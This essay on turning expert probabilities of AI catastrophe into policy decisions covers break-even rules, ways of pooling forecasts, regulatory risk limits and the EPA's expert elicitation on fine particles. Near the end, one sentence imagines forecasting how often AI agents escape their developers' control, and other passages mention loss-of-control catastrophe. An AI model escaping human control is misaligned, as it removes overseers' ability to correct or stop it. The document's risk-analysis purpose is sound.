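Supporters of the estimates should trust them less if they do not change in response to events, or if AI researchers give far lower answers on a "1 in X" scale. Short-term forecasts offer another test. Suppose someone in 2026 finds Marcus Williams's estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe within three years and a rival estimate of 1% equally credible. If no catastrophe has happened by then, she should put the odds at about 77 to 23 in favour of the lower estimate. But Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it cannot be tested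 if governments respond with either.

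## How can a probability be turned into a decision?

Officials can turn a probability into a decision by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent on average. This comparison needs four numbers, but surveys of AI researchers usually provide only the probability.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a disaster has a probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution that costs *C* removes a fraction *r* of the risk, so the probability falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*). Economists call a probability multiplied by a loss the expected loss. Here it falls from *pL* to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, which saves *prL*. The precaution is worth taking if this saving exceeds its cost, or in other words if

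*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

If a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion and precautions would remove 10% of the risk, the precautions are worth $10 billion for each percentage point of the catastrophe's probability. A $10 billion precaution breaks even at a probability of 1%, and a $70 billion one at 7%.

The invented panel of eleven experts gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 9.4%. Both figures justify the $10 billion precaution, so an official could buy it without choosing between the median and the mean. Only the mean justifies the $70 billion precaution.

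The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. Suppose there is a 5% risk of a $1 trillion loss over a century. A single payment of $10 billion that protects people for the whole century is worth it, because it saves $50 billion on average. A programme that costs $10 billion *every year* is not, because 5% over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.05% a year, so the programme would save only about $0.5 billion a year.

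The downsides also include what people lose by getting AI later or using it less, such as when medicines are delayed. Another is the risk of losing to China, which worries President Trump.

### Mean or median?

The expected loss depends on the mean if an official thinks that each of the eleven experts is equally likely to be right. The table shows what the $70 billion precaution would achieve in each case:

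| Expert's answer | Experts who gave it | Average loss prevented | Gain after paying $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | $0 | −$70 billion |
| 1% | 1 | $10 billion | −$60 billion |
| 2% | 1 | $20 billion | −$50 billion |
| 5% | 3 | $50 billion | −$20 billion |
| 10% | 2 | $100 billion | $30 billion |
| 25% | 1 | $250 billion | $180 billion |
| 40% | 1 | $400 billion | $330 billion |
| Average of the eleven | | $94 billion | $24 billion |

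Seven of the eleven experts would reject the precaution, but it still gains $24 billion on average because it would save so much if one of the most worried experts were right.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each way of combining probabilities is correct. Averaging is correct if one of several rival cases applies and nobody knows which. Disagreement about extinction from AI seems to fit that description. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament that traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview.

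The official doesn't have to weight the two groups equally, though. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the median AI specialist gave 12%. Any weighted average of the two is above 1%, but it exceeds 7% only if the official gives the specialists more than half the weight.

The median is the right summary for a vote. If each expert votes according to their own estimate, a majority will support a precaution exactly when the median is above the break-even probability. The median also protects against exaggeration. If the panel's most worried member had said 10% instead of 40%, the mean would have been 6.6%, and the $70 billion precaution would have failed. Using the mean would therefore let one expert get the precaution approved by inflating their answer, which would not move the median. The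 disadvantage is that the median also would not change if four experts were certain of disaster, when most officials would want to act.

### Averaging the odds

Many forecasting researchers prefer to combine experts' probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. For these two odds it is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%, while the ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same 10% and 1% in the case of someone who doesn't know which of two experts to trust, and favours the ordinary mean.

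The main attraction of taking the geometric mean of the odds is that a confident low estimate counts for more than it does in an ordinary mean. Suppose one expert says 10% and a better-informed one says 1 in 1,000. If the second lowers her estimate to 1 in 10,000, the ordinary mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, expressed as probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this as a reason for using the method, which statisticians also call logarithmic pooling.

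In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 questions about world politics, and the geometric mean of odds scored better than the mean or the median. But the answers to those questions soon became known, and the scores do not reflect the consequences of a mistake. Tammet and colleagues warn that methods can look equally good at a threshold of 50% while giving very different probabilities. For two reports of 30% and 80%, the formulas they compare give results from 55% to 86%, all above 50%. If an official's break-even probability were 70%, the decision would depend on which formula was used.

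The method fails for the panel of eleven because two members answered 0%. Their odds are zero, which makes the whole product zero. The combined estimate is therefore 0% whatever the other nine think, and neither precaution would be worth buying. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and notes that the ordinary mean avoids it. Zeros are common in real surveys, and made up a quarter of the answers to ESPAI's general question in 2022.

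Researchers who want to use odds have to do something about the zeros. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes a survey of 42 people, in which the writer changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, reasoning that nobody meant complete certainty. One side effect, which the essay admits is inelegant, was that an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%. For the panel, the treatment of the zeros settles both decisions:

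| Treatment of the two zeros | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability | $10 billion precaution (needs 1%) | $70 billion precaution (needs 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them at 0% | 0% | No | No |
| Change them to 1 in a million | 0.97% | No | No |
| Change them to 0.1% | 3.3% | Yes | No |
| Change them to 1% | 5.0% | Yes | No |
| Leave them out | 7.04% | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary mean changes much less. Replacing the zeros with 1% raises it from 9.4% to 9.5%, though leaving them out raises it to 11.4%.

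### The value of finding out

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, although its respondents' own estimates averaged 23%. The essay argues that such a catastrophe requires several steps to all happen, so one unlikely step makes the whole sequence unlikely. It concludes that we probably live in a world where the true risk is below 3%. An official who compares costs and benefits also has to count the less likely worlds where the risk is much higher, because those can account for most of the expected harm.

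The essay's headline figure is less useful than its advice to funders, which is to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. If an official could learn which expert on the panel was right before paying $70 billion, she would pay only if it was one of the four most worried. Her average gain would rise from $24 billion to $52 billion, so she should be willing to spend up to $28 billion on the answer. No research programme could provide the answer with certainty, so the real value is lower, but it could still be large compared with the cost of a survey.

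### How much would the policy help?

The fraction of the risk that a policy removes matters as much as the probability, because the expected benefit is proportional to their product. At the panel's median probability of 5%, the $70 billion precaution is worth buying if it removes more than 14% of the risk. At the mean of 9.4%, it has to remove more than 7.5%. If it removes less than 0.7%, it is not worth buying even if the disaster is certain.

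Surveys rarely ask experts what fraction of the risk a policy would remove. ESPAI asks how likely a disaster is, but not how much a licensing scheme or a pause would reduce that probability. MIT's comparison of current trends with reasonable precautions comes closer, but it covers precautions in general, and legislators vote on specific ones.

The fraction can also be negative, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe it is for restrictions on AI development. If they are right, even a 50% chance of extinction would not be an argument for restrictions. People who disagree need evidence that restrictions reduce the risk, which a higher p(doom) doesn't provide.

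### When the loss is human extinction

A loss of $10 trillion is less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output, so it is far too low an estimate for extinction. Suppose officials count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, much less than US agencies have usually assumed. The loss is then $8,000 trillion, and the $70 billion precaution breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 11,000. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is more than forty times as high.

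With a loss this large, nearly every published estimate is high enough to justify a precaution that removes 10% of the risk. At the superforecasters' figure, a precaution would need to remove only 0.23% of the risk to be justified. Officials who argue about whether the risk is 0.4% or 5% should therefore spend more time on whether the precaution works and what else it would cost.

Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that the break-even probability is practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. The rule is then useless, because it can be used to justify precautions that contradict each other. For example, some people could claim that banning superintelligence slightly reduces the risk, while others could claim the same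 about building it before a hostile country does.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the calculation when the loss is finite. They write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, yet nobody can back up the 1% figure. This is a good reason to distrust the result when it favors measures with large downsides, but a weaker reason to reject measures with small downsides, which would still be worthwhile if the risk were only 0.01%.

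### Limits on risk

Some regulators set a maximum risk that nobody may impose on others, whatever the benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published its limits in 2001. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have not chosen the risk. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Operators must keep reducing risks between those levels until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

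The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals limit the risk from nuclear plants relative to the other risks people face. Living near a plant should raise a person's risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1%, and the same limit applies to their risk of dying of cancer. The commission's staff also use a working benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core.

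The estimates for AI look high by HSE's standards. ESPAI's median of 5% over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year for each person on Earth, five times the limit for the public, although it includes disempowerment as well as death. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within the limit but about fifty times the broadly acceptable level, so a company would still have to reduce the risk wherever it reasonably could.

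A limit suits a hazard that one identifiable operator creates and other people bear, because the operator has to prove that the risk is low enough. A limit also requires a way to measure the risk. Engineers estimate the chance of core damage partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no AI company could show that its model has less than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing extinction, and nobody could show that the chance is higher. Limits would work better for narrower dangers that engineers can test.

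### Precaution

Precaution can guide a decision when nobody knows the probability. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This approach suits irreversible harms, especially if the precaution is cheap or easy to reverse. Buying the swine flu vaccine in 1976 was a precaution of this kind, but injecting people with it was not, because nobody could undo the injections.

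The precautionary principle gives little guidance when every option carries a serious threat. A pause in AI development might prevent a loss of control but let a hostile state take the lead. Officials who look at only one of these dangers can call either pausing or speeding up precautionary, depending on which danger they pick. They would need at least rough probabilities for both to choose between the two policies.

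### Measures that suit a range of estimates

Officials can also look for measures that do well whichever expert is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If a precaution has other benefits worth *B*, the break-even probability falls to (*C* − *B*) / (*rL*). When those benefits cover the cost, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe, as long as it doesn't make one more likely.

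Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on defences against ordinary cyberattacks. They would prevent $12 billion of everyday damage and also remove 1% of the risk of a $10 trillion AI catastrophe. The table compares them with the $70 billion precaution, which has no other benefits:

| Probability of catastrophe | Gain from the $70 billion precaution | Gain from the cyber defences |
|---|---|---|
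| 0% | −$70 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% | −$20 billion | $7 billion |
| 9.4% | $24 billion | $11 billion |
| 40% | $330 billion | $42 billion |

The cyber defences never lose money, so politicians who can't agree on a probability could still agree to buy them. But if the risk is high, the defences achieve much less than the expensive precaution. A government that adopts only measures like the cyber defences is in effect assuming that the risk is low. It would do better to buy them now and keep studying the expensive precaution.

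### Twelve experts on fine particles

The EPA has formally used experts' probabilities about fine particles to calculate the costs and benefits of its rules. These particles are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across. Prevented deaths made up 85–95% of the monetary benefits in the agency's main analyses of clean air policy, so uncertainty about the deaths affected almost all of the total. In 2002 the National Research Council advised the agency to express such uncertainty as probability distributions, and to ask experts where data were scarce or conflicting.

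EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes how a contractor, Industrial Economics, interviewed twelve experts about deaths from fine particles after a pilot study with five experts. Other scientists nominated the twelve, which limited the agency's influence over who took part. Eight were epidemiologists, three were toxicologists and one came from medicine. They received a book of evidence and attended a workshop before their interviews, which lasted about eight hours each. The interviewers asked first about biological mechanisms, possible errors in the main studies and the chance that fine particles cause deaths at all.

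Each expert then estimated how much yearly deaths among American adults would fall if the average level of fine particles fell by one microgram per cubic metre. They gave a range, with what they thought was a 5% chance that the true value was below it and a 5% chance that it was above it. They could adjust their answers after seeing them on a graph. This question was about the effect of reducing pollution, which is what a regulator needs to know. ESPAI has no equivalent question about the effect of a rule on AI.

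Ten of the twelve experts thought there was at least a 90% chance that fine particles cause deaths. The other two said 70% and 35%. The experts' median estimates of the effect ranged from 0.7% to 1.6% fewer deaths. At a second workshop, the project team showed the experts everyone's answers without names, but did not push them to agree. Four adjusted their judgments, and only one of them changed the numbers in his distribution.

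The published study identifies each expert by a letter and shows their distribution and their probability that the link is causal. The team also found that no single expert changed the combined result by more than 8%, whereas leaving the most worried expert out of the invented panel of eleven lowers the mean by a third. The particle experts disagreed less because they were mostly interpreting the same few long-term studies of deaths in American cities. Two of the twelve, Arden Pope and Douglas Dockery, had led studies of this kind that the agency relied on, so they were partly judging their own work.

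The US Environmental Protection Agency was cautious with such estimates at first. GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, examined a draft analysis that appeared before the twelve-expert study was finished. It found that the agency had left its estimates of health benefits out of the executive summary because it considered them too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, write that the agency later used the twelve experts' judgments in dozens of analyses, including those for its 2006 and 2012 reviews of the particle limits.

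When two major studies gave different estimates of deaths, the agency published a result for each and told readers not to average them, because nobody knew how likely each was to be right. This was honest about the disagreement, but an official who has to approve or reject a rule must still decide how much weight to give each result, unless the rule is worth its cost under both or neither.

### The argument over false precision

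In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). A spokesperson said the EPA would still consider health effects, and the agency promised to resume the calculations once its models were rigorous enough.

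Hubbell and Krupnick make a strong case, though Hubbell has an interest in defending the old methods because he once led the EPA team behind its software for estimating health benefits. The agency had published ranges as well as single estimates for decades, and costs are uncertain too. In the first analysis under the new approach, on combustion turbines, the agency still gave figures for companies' costs and discussed their uncertainty in six lines. An official who sees a dollar figure for costs but none for benefits may well treat the benefits as zero, and then any rule that costs anything would fail a comparison of costs and benefits.

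The experts' doubts also seem too small to justify leaving the benefits out. When the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Applying the most sceptical expert's 35% would cut this to about $27, and also halving the effect on deaths would leave about $13. The $77 is the top of the agency's range, so the real margin may be smaller.

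The EPA also asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit, arguing among other things that the previous administration had ignored the costs to businesses. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). Hubbell and Krupnick point out that the law often bars the agency from basing a rule on its cost and benefit estimates. The estimates help it compare options and justify its choice to the public.

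### Publishing every answer

Researchers could make AI surveys more useful to officials, with little extra work, by always publishing every answer, without names, along with the averages. An official could then calculate the share of experts whose estimates exceed the break-even probability of the policy she is considering, instead of relying on a standard threshold such as 10%. In the panel of eleven, for example, four experts gave estimates above 7%. She could also check whether one or two people were determining the result.

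Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and consider the 2022 tournament a good example of this. A survey of thousands can't collect explanations for every answer, but its organizers could ask a random subset of respondents for their reasons. This would make weak reasoning easier to spot, though it would not supply the missing evidence about extinction.

### Asking what a policy would do

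Researchers could ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe with and without a specific rule. An expert who says 10% without mandatory safety testing and 8% with it estimates that testing removes a fifth of the risk. An official could use that estimate directly in the break-even rule.

If each expert estimates the risk both with and without a rule, some may report a difference because they think the researchers expect one. Putting the two questions to separate random groups avoids this but requires a very large sample. In the 2023 ESPAI, a gap of 1.8 percentage points between groups of 1,321 and 655 people could have been due to chance. A rule that removed a tenth of a 16% risk would produce a gap of only 1.6 points, so a survey would probably need several thousand respondents to detect it. Long interviews with a dozen experts, like the EPA's, may be a better way to estimate a rule's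 effect.

This is the most valuable change, because officials know least about the effects of policies. If experts turn out to have little idea what a rule would achieve, officials should know that before paying for it.

### Questions that events can score

Short-range questions help officials learn which forecasters to trust, but a weak definition can make the answers useless. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. AI as Normal Technology reports that the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was so weak that the forecast meant little for policy. They would prefer forecasts of effects on jobs or military spending, though these are harder to define and measure.

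Researchers can reward people for predicting one another's forecasts of events decades away, a method called reciprocal scoring. In tests that included forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, because forecasters have little evidence to converge on and may instead converge on the medians published after the last tournament.

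The most useful short-range questions would be about steps toward a disaster, such as how often AI agents will escape their developers' control in the next year. Accurate answers would help an official decide whose warnings to take seriously while there is still time to act, though they would not prove that a forecaster is right about extinction.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could also use the break-even rule to help decide beforehand what evidence would make them adopt a precaution. Suppose an official puts the risk at 2%, but the $70 billion precaution is justified only if the risk is at least 7%. Her odds would have to rise from 1:49 to about 1:13, which takes evidence roughly 3.7 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. Experts could judge in advance which test results or incidents would be strong enough, and which would make it safe to relax a rule.

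A trigger must be hard for companies to hide or redefine. Doubts about biological weapons triggered stricter safeguards at Anthropic in May 2025, but the company had written the rule, run the tests and judged the results itself. A government would want outside testers and a requirement that companies report incidents, and it would have to adopt the rule before anyone knew which company it would affect first.

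### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They produce a yearly report that summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. Governments that distrust ESPAI because of its funders might listen to such a panel.

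The panel's job is to assess existing research, and little research exists on how much particular policies would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The members could say so, and where they disagree they could publish each expert's judgment separately, as the EPA did, instead of seeking a statement that everyone can sign. A yearly schedule leaves little time for anything more ambitious, since the EPA's full study took nearly two years to answer one question about one pollutant.

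The panel could ask a separate group of experts one policy question at a time, such as how much mandatory testing would reduce the chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic. These experts could update their answers each year based on new test results and incidents, so governments would also see how fast expert opinion was changing.
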